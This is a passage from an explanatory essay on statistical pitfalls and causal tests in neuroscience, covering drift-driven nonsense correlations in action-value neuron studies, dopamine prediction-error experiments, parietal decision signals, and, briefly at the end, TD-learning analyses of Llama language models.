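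Recordings from real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein matched the same simulated action values to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were hearing tones and had no choices to make. The test classed 36 per cent of the monkey's neurons and 23 per cent of the rats' as action-value neurons.

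This happens because the t test treats each trial as independent evidence. Action values change slowly because they average over past rewards, and firing rates change slowly as electrodes shift and animals become tired or full. If a neuron happens to fire a little faster during the 40 trials when the left side gives the most reward, those trials are closer to one coincidence than to 40. In a session with four blocks, a couple of such coincidences are enough to make the neuron appear to represent an action value.

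A standard approximation shows how large the error is. Suppose that each series correlates with its own previous value, by a for one series and b for the other, and that this dependence fades geometrically over later trials. If the series are independent of each other, the variance of the correlation between them over n trials is roughly

(1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

whereas the t test assumes 1/n. With a and b both at 0.9, the second factor is 9.5, so chance correlations spread about three times as widely as the test allows for, and about 53 per cent of unrelated pairs will pass at the 5 per cent level. Running more trials doesn't help, because the true spread and the test's threshold shrink at the same rate. But if either a or b is zero, the factor is 1 and the test is accurate. Drift does harm only when both series have it.

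More data makes false positives more likely when two variables are independent random walks. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, explain that as two such walks get longer, the variance of the correlation between them settles at about 0.241, a standard deviation of 0.49. This is because a long random walk, scaled down, has the same statistical shape as a short one, with a few large swings dominating both. The correlation needed for significance keeps falling, to 0.044 with 2,000 observations, so the false-positive rate approaches 100 per cent. Xie and Zhu prove that the same happens with rank correlations, which ignore the size of the swings. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in their simulation, the proportion of false action-value neurons did not fall.

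Statisticians have called these "nonsense correlations" since the 1920s. *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021), a satirical demonstration, compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with Bitcoin and Ethereum prices at the time of the recordings. About 70 per cent of the neurons correlated significantly with one or the other, and about 35 per cent still did after a strict correction for the number of tests.

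Nor is it enough to check predictions on trials left out of the fitting. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable. When he held out random trials, the neurons appeared to predict the variable in every simulation, because each held-out trial had neighbours in the training set. Holding out continuous stretches still gave false positives in 54 per cent of simulations when the variable switched between blocks, and in 92 per cent when it changed smoothly. (Probes trained on successive tokens in a language model can fail in the same way.)

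### Comparing a neuron with other sessions

Some researchers had tried to remove the drift, for example by adding the neuron's spike counts on earlier trials to the regression. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that these corrections still identified too many unrelated neurons as representing action values, because nobody has a complete model of how a neuron drifts. Their own test leaves the drift in place and changes what the neuron's correlation with action value is compared with.

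The session permutation test first regresses a neuron's spike counts on the action values from its own session, as usual. It then repeats the regression with action values from many other sessions, which the neuron cannot have encoded. Because those values also drift, the resulting t statistics show how large a t this neuron produces by coincidence. The neuron passes only if the t from its own session is more extreme than 95 per cent of those from the other sessions. In simulations, about 10 per cent of random-walk neurons passed, as expected by chance, along with 29 per cent of neurons that did encode action values.

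Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied session permutation to 214 neurons that other researchers had recorded from the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum) of rats choosing between actions. With a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, the standard regression classed 32 per cent of the recordings as encoding action values. With session permutation, the figure fell to 3.6 per cent, and about 2 per cent would pass by chance.

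This undermines the original evidence more than it shows that action values are absent. In their published reports, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's reviewers objected that the test misses about 70 per cent of genuine action-value neurons. They also pointed out that the recordings came from the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where the original researchers had found little coding of action value. The stronger claims concerned the dorsal striatum, but the raw data for those claims were not publicly available.

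### A learner that has no action values

Even a neuron whose activity really does depend on the task may encode something other than an action value. To show this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. It stores a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−W)). After each trial, W changes by

α(2R − 1)(a − p)

where R is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. They set the learning rate α to 0.17. When W is 0, both actions are equally likely. A reward for action 1 then raises W by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085, which raises p to 0.52, while a missing reward lowers W by the same amount.

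Averaged over the possible choices and outcomes, the change in W is 2αp(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the true reward probabilities. W therefore tends to move towards the better action, although the learner never estimates q₁ or q₂.

A researcher can still fit a Q-learning model to this learner's choices, and the fitted model gives two action values for every trial. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did this, then simulated neurons whose firing followed p and regressed their spike counts on the fitted values. The standard test classified only 14 per cent of these neurons as encoding policy. It classified 38 per cent as action-value neurons, four times the 9.5 per cent expected by chance.

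The mistake comes from treating a coefficient that isn't significant as if it were zero. A policy neuron depends on both action values, with opposite signs. Suppose its two t statistics would average 1.5 and −1.5 over many repetitions, with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a 31 per cent chance of passing the threshold of 2 in absolute value. If the errors are independent, both pass 10 per cent of the time, neither passes 48 per cent of the time, and exactly one passes 43 per cent of the time. In that last case the neuron appears to encode only one action's value, but only because noise put one statistic past the threshold and not the other. With a much stronger signal, averaging 4 and −4, only about 4 per cent would be misclassified this way. The test makes this error most often with moderately noisy neurons, which are common.

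Many studies add the animal's actual choice to the regression to guard against this. In the simulation, doing so reduced the share of neurons falsely identified as action-value neurons only from 38 to 36 per cent.

Rewriting the regression gives a better test:

b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(Q₁ − Q₂)

For a policy neuron, b₂ = −b₁, so the coefficient on the sum of the values is zero, while for a state-value neuron the coefficient on the difference is zero. Both coefficients are nonzero for a neuron that encodes one action's value, so researchers can require both to be significant instead of requiring only one of b₁ and b₂ to be.

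Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found 22 papers that related striatal activity to action values. Eleven either didn't distinguish action values from policy or reported policy signals. Six analysed action values separately, but all used blocks, which exposed them to drift.

### The reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), Shin, Jang and colleagues reanalysed recordings from their earlier studies. Their main dataset covered three parts of the striatum, four areas of frontal cortex and the hippocampus, recorded from 27 rats that chose between the two arms of a maze over 383 sessions. They counted a neuron if its activity was significantly related to either action value, at a threshold that 5 per cent of neurons would pass by chance.

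Besides session permutation, they used three tests based on surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep the drift but have no connection between neuron and behaviour. In the pseudosession test, a fitted learning model simulates new sessions, and its action values replace those from other real sessions. The other two tests alter the neural data by phase randomisation. A Fourier transform splits the spike counts into waves of different frequencies, and the researcher shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. The new series drifts about as much as the old one, but at different times. One version also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

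With the three surrogate-data tests, Shin and colleagues found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation gave lower numbers, but they were still above chance in several areas, including the striatum, orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues argued that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides after about 40 trials in every session, so the value of going left rose and fell at similar times in any two sessions that began with the same arm better. A neuron that truly encoded that value would also correlate with the value from the other session, which the test uses for comparison, and would therefore fail. They noted that pseudosessions, which copy the block structure, have the same problem, and concluded that phase randomisation was probably more accurate.

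Harris's simulations give a reason to doubt that conclusion. Phase randomisation produced far too many false positives in them, while pseudosessions and session permutation did not. A Fourier transform treats a series as a loop, so a randomised version always ends near where it began, whereas real drift often ends far from its start. The transform represents the jump between the end and the start with fast waves, and randomisation scatters these throughout the session. The surrogate neurons therefore drift less smoothly than the real ones and predict behaviour less well, so the real neurons appear to predict it better than chance.

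Shin and colleagues had checked all four tests on simulated unrelated neurons, and each gave about 5 per cent false positives. But the underlying rates of those neurons had a correlation of 0.8 from one trial to the next, which falls to about 0.11 after ten trials, and a block is much longer than that. The reviewers had complained that an earlier version of these simulations matched the correlation in real neurons only from one trial to the next. The researchers replied that they had tried to reproduce the full pattern and failed, probably because real neurons drift on many timescales. But the reviewers also recommended phase randomisation, and one of them found in separate simulations that the ends of a session caused only slight problems for it.

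The session-permutation result is therefore the most persuasive part of the reply. If that test errs by being too strict, neurons that pass it deserve more confidence. One remaining weakness is that Shin and colleagues used a binomial test to decide whether an area had more such neurons than expected by chance. That test assumes that neurons are independent, but The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that neurons recorded at the same time are not independent.

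Shin and colleagues addressed policy by arguing that few areas contain only one kind of signal. Depending on the area, between 26 and 63 per cent of the action-value neurons also correlated with the sum of the two values, which a pure policy neuron should not do. In all the rat areas, signals for the sum were stronger than signals for the difference. They concluded that individual neurons carry mixtures of action value, state value and policy.

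This is evidence against the idea that these neurons encode only policy. It is weaker evidence that the brain computes action values, because the brain could instead use an actor–critic algorithm, in which one component learns the state value and another learns the policy. This algorithm has signals resembling the sum and difference of the action values, but it does not compute the action values themselves. Shin and colleagues found that the sum and difference were more strongly represented than the individual action values in the ventral striatum and all four frontal areas, but not in the dorsal striatum.

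In their summary of the first version of Shin and colleagues' paper, the reviewers called the treatment of drift convincing, "although not elegantly" done, and the part on correlated variables "less convincing". One reviewer noted that the sum and difference are combinations of the two action values, so a regression cannot establish which of these variables a neuron "really" encodes. Another thought the distinction misguided, because a neuron might encode the value of an action relative to its alternatives and still encode value. Shin and colleagues shortened the section and kept it as a rebuttal. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had defended the distinction in their own paper, pointing out that researchers cite action-value neurons as evidence that the brain computes action values on the way to a choice. A signal that a learner without action values would also produce can't support that claim.

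More recent recordings strengthen the evidence that slow drift does not explain away action-value neurons, but they don't settle whether the neurons encode action values or a policy. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,109 striatal neurons in eight mice that learned which way to turn a wheel, with stimulation of their dopamine neurons as the reward. Using comparison data that preserved the slow correlations, they classed 20.2 per cent of the neurons as encoding action values. The proportion was 27.3 per cent in the middle portion of the dorsal striatum and 13.6 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, so the 2018 reanalysis may have used recordings from a region with relatively few such neurons. But Q-learning, REINFORCE and actor–critic models fitted the mice's choices about equally well,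 and simulations confirmed that the task could not distinguish between them. The researchers took their action values from a Q-learning model for convenience.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The most reliable protection against drift is to choose the regressor at random on each trial, so that it does not change slowly as the neuron's firing does. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed presenting four contexts in random order, each with its own colour and pair of reward probabilities. Once the animal has learned them, the researcher regresses spike counts on the reward probabilities. Using action values estimated from behaviour would bring the problem back, because these still change gradually as the animal learns. In simulated sessions of 400 trials, of which the last 200 were analysed, 59 per cent of action-value neurons passed the test, compared with 8.5 per cent of random-walk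 neurons, which is slightly below the chance level.

The same design can help distinguish action-value neurons from policy neurons. The sum and difference of two quantities are uncorrelated when the quantities have equal variance, and the experimenter can choose reward probabilities that meet this condition. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein required a neuron to correlate significantly with both the sum and the difference, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed, compared with 5 per cent of policy neurons and 0.2 per cent of random-walk neurons. A policy neuron can pass if it correlates with the difference and, by chance, with the sum, so clearly more than 5 per cent of an area's neurons must pass before the result is evidence that the area contains action-value neurons.

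Researchers who study learning can't wait until it is over. Harris recommends that they randomise the timing of the blocks and use the same random procedure to generate alternative block sequences, called pseudosessions. If the neurons predict the real sequence better than they predict 95 per cent of the pseudosessions, the relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence, however much the neurons drift. For behaviour that the experimenter doesn't control, such as running speed, he recommends session permutation, which needs at least five sessions.

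With only one session, researchers can use the test in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020). They measure the association between the middle stretch of one series and the simultaneous stretch of the other, then slide the second series by up to 19 trials in each direction, remeasuring at each shift. They reject coincidence only if the unshifted association is stronger than all 38 others. Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can have a stronger association than every other position within 19 steps of it, so the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 20. The proof requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on how far into the session it is. A neuron that reliably fires less as the animal gets full would not be stationary.

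None of these tests for drift can separate action value from policy. Pseudosessions can't easily be extended to do it either, because a different block sequence would have led the animal to make different choices, and nobody knows what those would have been. One of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's reviewers suggested separating the two through the choice of rewards instead. Suppose that an animal chooses according to the ratio of the values, and picks A 80 per cent of the time when A is worth four times as much as B. Three kinds of trial would then give each candidate signal a different pattern:

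| Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A | Sum of values | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 0 |

A neuron that encodes the value of A should respond equally on the second and third kinds of trial and differently on the first. A policy neuron should respond equally on the first and second. The design works only if the animal chooses by ratio, which the experimenter would have to establish first.

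The same reviewer raised an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Some learning algorithms without action values store a separate strength for each action and convert the strengths into choice probabilities. A neuron that encoded the strength of one action might look very much like an action-value neuron, even though the strength is not an estimate of reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accepted that their tests can rule out only the alternatives that researchers have specified.

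## Interventions on dopamine neurons and parietal cortex

In two famous cases where neural activity matches a theory, researchers have changed the activity as well as recording it. When they stimulated dopamine neurons, animals learned, much as temporal difference (TD) learning predicts. In one prominent study, monkeys decided about as well as before when researchers silenced an area of the parietal cortex whose activity seems to follow a decision as it forms. Neither result has settled which algorithm the brain runs.

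### Adding a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the TD error. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. They responded to unexpected and missing rewards, fired more when a cue that predicted reward appeared, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived.

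The burst at the cue could be an error, as in TD learning, or the cue's value itself, and the two are hard to distinguish using recordings from simple tasks. Researchers can also test the theory with optogenetics. They insert a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then use a laser to switch those neurons on or off for about a second at a time.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method to create a prediction error where none should occur. Their experiment relied on blocking, in which a rat that already knows a tone predicts sugar water learns little about a flashing lamp later added to the tone, even though sugar follows the lamp every time. TD learning explains this by adding up the values of the cues present. If the sugar is worth 1 and the tone already has a value of 1, the error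 when the sugar arrives is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the lamp's value stays at zero. But if a dopamine burst acts as the error, an artificial burst when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the lamp. With an artificial error of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, the lamp's value would rise to 0.1 in one trial.

Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in one group of rats each time the rats received sugar during the tone and lamp. For comparison, they gave the same laser pulses to a second group without the light-sensitive protein, and stimulated a third group between trials. The next day, they showed all the rats the lamp alone. The first time they saw it, the rats that had been stimulated during sugar delivery spent more time at the sugar port than either comparison group, but the difference averaged over three presentations fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

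A second experiment gave clearer results. After the rats had learned that a sound predicted sugar, the researchers withheld the sugar and stimulated dopamine neurons when it would have arrived. TD learning predicts that this stimulation will counteract the negative error that normally makes an animal stop responding. The stimulated rats kept visiting the port more than the other rats, and they still did so a day later without stimulation, though less than before the sugar stopped.

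The idea that dopamine carries value also predicts that the rat will learn about the lamp. If the burst made the sugar seem better than the rat expected, another part of the brain could compute the error. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two flavours they liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation, which counts against this explanation.

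### Removing the signal at a cue

The dopamine burst at a cue needed a separate test because, in TD learning, it should cause the animal to learn about whatever came before the cue. The test uses second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a sound because the sound comes before a lamp that already predicts reward, even though no reward follows on these trials.

Researchers trained 16 rats this way with two sounds, and silenced the dopamine neurons as the lamp came on after one sound but not the other. When the rats later heard each sound alone, they responded less to the one that had been followed by silencing. The difference was modest (z = 1.9, significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test), but a separate group of rats showed it too.

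This result agrees with TD learning, but it would also follow if the burst carried the lamp's value, because silencing the burst would leave no value to pass back to the sound. The researchers had therefore also silenced the neurons in the same rats during blocking, when the lamp came on with a new sound before the reward. The table shows the errors each account predicts, assuming the lamp and the reward are each worth 1 and the discount is 0.9.

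| | Second-order conditioning: error when the lamp follows the sound | Blocking: error when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No silencing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Silencing removes an error | 0 | 0 |
| Silencing removes the lamp's value | 0 | 1 |

If the burst carried value, silencing it would make the reward surprising again, and the rats would learn about the new sound. Instead, they learned equally little about the sounds that accompanied the lamp with and without silencing, and more about a sound that accompanied a cue with no history of reward. The same laser impaired second-order conditioning in the same rats, which is evidence against the possibility that this null result arose because the laser failed to silence the neurons.

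### Separating value from its rate of change

Dopamine also rises slowly as an animal approaches a reward, and some researchers had proposed that these ramps represent value. In *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019) tested this by having mice travel through a virtual-reality scene towards a reward. The researchers changed the speed of the scene, paused it, or teleported the mouse forward. A TD error is roughly the change in value from one moment to the next, so these manipulations should affect value and error very differently.

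Suppose a position has a value of 10, each step forward raises it by 20 per cent, and the discount is 0.9. After five steps the value is 24.9.

| Event | Value afterwards | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step from the first position | 12 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary step after five steps | 29.9 | 2.0 |
| Teleport from the first position to the sixth | 24.9 | 12.4 |
| Pause at the sixth position | 24.9 | −2.5 |

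On an ordinary run, value and prediction error both ramp up. After a teleport, value jumps and stays high, while the error spikes for one step and then falls back to 2.0. Kim and colleagues found that the ramps in dopamine neurons' firing and in dopamine release in the striatum fitted prediction errors rather than value.

This is good evidence that the signal is specific to prediction error rather than value. It doesn't fully explain the ramps, because perfectly learned values would rise by only about 11 per cent per step. The discount would exactly cancel that rise, so the error would be zero all the way to the reward. An explanation based on TD learning therefore has to include a reason why the values rise more steeply.

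### A rival algorithm for the same signal

The interventions so far have compared prediction error with value, but dopamine might belong to a different learning algorithm. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned. In standard TD learning, the stimulation should have added value to the preceding cues. The cues gained no value but became associated with the events that followed them, even when those events were themselves cues without value.

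Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a more radical alternative, in which the animal learns retrospectively. In TD learning, the animal learns prospectively, by predicting what will follow when a cue appears. In their algorithm, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal checks whether a cue preceded it more often than expected by chance. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn this association into a prediction. In this algorithm, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. A cue becomes important in this sense once the animal has learned that it causes reward.

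The prospective and retrospective associations are usually similar, but extra rewards can make them differ. Suppose a cue appears ten times, reward follows each time, and the animal also receives 30 rewards without the cue. The probability of reward after the cue is still 1, but the probability that the cue came before a given reward is only 10/40, or 0.25.

Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where they considered the evidence for prediction errors strongest. These are five of them:

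| Test | TD prediction | Retrospective prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give inexperienced mice sugar at random times | Response to sugar starts high and falls slightly | Response to sugar grows |
| Compare sugar after short and long waits | Smaller response after a long wait | Larger response after a long wait |
| Lengthen the delay from cue to reward from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Response to the cue hardly changes |
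| Repeat a cue before the reward from its previous appearance has arrived | Response falls below baseline | Response is smaller but still positive |
| Suppress dopamine from the second of two successive cues until the reward | No learning about the first cue | Slower learning about the first cue |

In all eleven tests, the results matched the retrospective prediction. The growing response to sugar is especially hard to explain as a prediction error, because the mice had no reason to expect the first drop, so later drops couldn't have been more surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't simply discovering that they liked sugar.

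These experiments test TD learning only given assumptions about how a mouse divides time into states. For example, the prediction about repeated cues depends on the assumption that a second cue resets the mouse's expectation, as if a new trial had begun. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that TD learning might fit their data with a different set of states, but argue that this freedom to choose states makes the theory unfalsifiable unless its supporters specify them in advance.

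The optogenetic experiments can't distinguish between the two algorithms. Jeong and colleagues' simulations also reproduce blocking, and under their account an artificial burst at the sugar would mark it as an event whose causes are worth learning. The account also predicts that silencing dopamine at the lamp would stop the rat from learning that the sound comes before it, which matches the result in second-order conditioning. Steinberg and colleagues had good evidence by 2013 that dopamine bursts cause learning, but the dispute over which learning algorithm the bursts are part of sharpened nearly a decade later and continues.

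### New tests in 2025 and 2026

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the retrospective account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* by giving mice extra rewards, some uncued and others after a separate cue. Both kinds reduce the proportion of rewards that follow the original cue, so a simple retrospective learner should respond to them in the same way. In a prospective account, uncued rewards raise the value of waiting in the box, so the original cue adds less, but rewards that follow a separate cue can be attributed to that cue. Qian and colleagues found that uncued rewards weakened the original association more, and concluded that learning is prospective.

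*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes that conclusion. If mice treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly equivalent, every announced reward also supports the association with the original cue, and only unannounced rewards weaken it. The retrospective account then also fits the result, but it needs an assumption about how animals generalise, much as TD learning needs one about states. Varying the similarity of the two cues would test this assumption, since the protection should shrink if the mice treat the cues as unrelated.

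*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) varied the time between rewards and found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time since the previous one. If rewards are ten times further apart, the mice need about a tenth as many, so the total training time stays the same. This pattern held across a 20-fold range in the number of rewards, and the paper shows that it follows from the retrospective algorithm. A standard TD learner uses the same learning rate on every trial, regardless of the time between trials. The learning rate could be made to depend on that time, but TD theory doesn't explain why it should.

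The gap between trials affects the ramps too. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar. Dopamine ramped up during the run when the gaps were short but not when they were long, although the mice reached a similar speed in both conditions. Any explanation of the ramps based on the shape of the value curve would have to account for why the gap changes that shape. *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function* (2026) extends TD learning to continuous time and derives both bursts and ramps from the extended theory.

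### Ramps in the parietal cortex

The parietal example comes from research on how monkeys make decisions from noisy evidence. A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way most of them are going, and looks at one of two targets to answer. According to the leading theory, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence:

x(next) = x + μ + noise

where μ is positive for motion in one direction, negative for motion in the other, and larger in size when the motion is stronger. The monkey decides when x reaches an upper or lower bound. This model, called drift diffusion, explains why weak motion leads to slower and less accurate answers.

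Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. If one of the targets is there, their average firing rate rises during trials on which the monkey chooses that target. The rate rises faster when the motion is stronger, so it closely resembles x.

But the average across trials can ramp even if the neuron never does. Suppose a neuron jumps once per trial from 10 to 30 impulses per second, and in four trials the jump comes at 200, 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. The average rate rises to 15 at the first of these times, then to 20, 25 and 30. Over hundreds of trials, these steps merge into a smooth slope. If stronger motion makes upward jumps earlier or more common, it also makes the slope steeper.

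In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) therefore compared ramping and stepping models on individual trials. They chose 40 LIP neurons whose average activity ramped, and fitted both models to the timing of each neuron's impulses without using the monkey's choices. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of impulses did, so the fits had probably captured a real feature of the neurons' activity.

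*Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”* (Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues, 2016) argued that the comparison was unfair to the ramping model. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, whereas the ramping model had to begin at a fixed time on every trial. The motion lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of it, so a brief ramp starting at an unpredictable time could easily be mistaken for a step. The comment also cited an experiment in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence. LIP neurons responded to each shape with a graded change in firing. If the neurons could step only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not shrink.

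A reanalysis, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), used a more realistic description of how neurons fire and still found that more neurons stepped than ramped. The researchers then made the ramping model more flexible and concluded that both kinds of activity occur. The choice of ramping model mattered as much as the data, because a stepping model can fit a ramping neuron better if the ramping model assumes the wrong kind of ramp.

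Recording many neurons at once avoids the need to average over trials. This was difficult in LIP because neurons that respond to the same place are scattered through the tissue (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, 2025). Using newer probes, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues found that the population's combined activity on single trials behaved like the drift-diffusion variable (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, 2024). This is strong evidence that LIP activity as a whole carries a running total. It doesn't show that each neuron does, because neurons stepping at different times within a trial could together produce a ramp, as Latimer and colleagues had already noted.

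### Silencing the area

LIP might carry the running total without contributing to the decision. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They first measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice across trials with the same motion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area or the other.

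Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which was not significant, and did not bias the monkeys towards either target. LIP had the smaller effect even though its activity correlates more strongly with their choices. If an area receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain, its activity will predict the choice almost perfectly without contributing to it. Each MT neuron supplies only a small part of the evidence, so its fluctuations hardly affect the choice, but the decision depends on MT as a whole.

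The drug silenced the neurons that Katz and colleagues were recording, which showed that it was working. It also changed behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas had taken over, but found none within or across sessions. Placing both targets on the same side, so that the monkeys would rely mostly on one hemisphere, made no clear difference.

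### Compensation

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that the earlier injections had missed too many of the relevant neurons, so they mapped these neurons in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier injections had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

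In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys got about 60 per cent of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. An analysis that averaged over whole sessions could therefore have missed most of the effect.

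Brain scans support the idea that other areas take over. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews two imaging studies and describes increased activity in several areas of both hemispheres after researchers silenced LIP on one side. The increase might reflect compensation, though scans alone can't show that the extra activity helped the monkeys.

Jeurissen and colleagues give good evidence that LIP influences decisions, but not that it accumulates evidence. Silencing an area that merely made one side of space more attractive would produce the same bias, and silencing LIP did bias choices in Katz and colleagues' free-choice task. If accumulation in LIP were essential, one might expect silencing it to make the monkeys less sensitive to the evidence, but Jeurissen and colleagues' results on this varied between animals. They reply that the intact LIP on the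 other side represents evidence for both answers, so losing one side should mainly cause a bias. If so, both theories predict a bias, and finding one does little to separate them.

### What a failure to find an effect can show

Katz and colleagues' result is still evidence against the idea that decisions depend on LIP. Suppose that a researcher considers it equally likely that LIP helps to compute decisions and that it only reflects them. If LIP does help, there might be a 60 per cent chance that compensation or incomplete silencing hides its contribution. If it only reflects decisions, the chance of finding no effect might be 95 per cent. After a null result, the probability that LIP helps is

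(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

so the result lowers the researcher's confidence without refuting the theory. If compensation were almost impossible and the chance of missing a real contribution were only 5 per cent, the same result would lower the probability to 0.05. Its force depends on how well researchers can rule out compensation, and Jeurissen and colleagues' findings make that look harder than it did in 2016.

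Drift diffusion could also be the right theory even if LIP contributed nothing to decisions, because the brain might accumulate evidence elsewhere and send LIP a copy. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, studied rats that accumulated evidence from sounds. Activity in both a frontal and a parietal area tracked the accumulated evidence, but silencing the parietal area had little effect on the rats' decisions, while silencing the frontal area impaired them.

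More informative interventions change one part of the supposed algorithm and measure another. Drift diffusion needs a mechanism that stops accumulation at a bound. If that mechanism lies outside LIP, damaging it should let the total in LIP climb higher before the monkey answers. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports such an experiment on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. When researchers silenced part of it, LIP activity built up for longer, and the firing rate just before the decision ended rose from 20.6 to 26.4 impulses per second. A general increase in LIP activity would not explain this, because the early build-up was slightly slower than normal.

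## Prediction errors in language models

Two recent studies looked for prediction errors inside large language models, using methods and some vocabulary from neuroscience. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) concluded that Meta's Llama 3 70B solves reward-learning problems by temporal difference (TD) learning. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) reported "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in several smaller models.

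### Three tasks for Llama

Llama's parameters stayed fixed throughout the first study, so anything it learned about a task came from its prompt. In one task, it chose Left or Right twice per episode. The first choice led to one of two states, an apple or an orange, and earned no points. The second earned some number of points and ended the episode. The same choices always had the same results, and the prompt listed every earlier episode in plain English. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each game, and often found the best path. A version with 8 billion parameters, instead of 70 billion, did no better than chance.

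Demircan and colleagues fitted several models to the choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the actual choices higher probabilities. Q-learning, which updates action values with TD errors, scored 2,729. A "myopic" version that ignores future reward scored 2,864, and a model that repeats earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than chance. Q-learning's advantage over the myopic version was consistent across games (p = 0.001) but small. The difference of 135 is spread over thousands of choices (60 per game), so Q-learning gave the average choice a probability only 2 to 3 per cent higher than the myopic version did.

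The myopic model is also a weak baseline. The first choice never earns points directly, so a learner that ignores future reward gives both options a value of zero and picks between them at random. Any algorithm that connects the first choice with the points that follow should outperform it.

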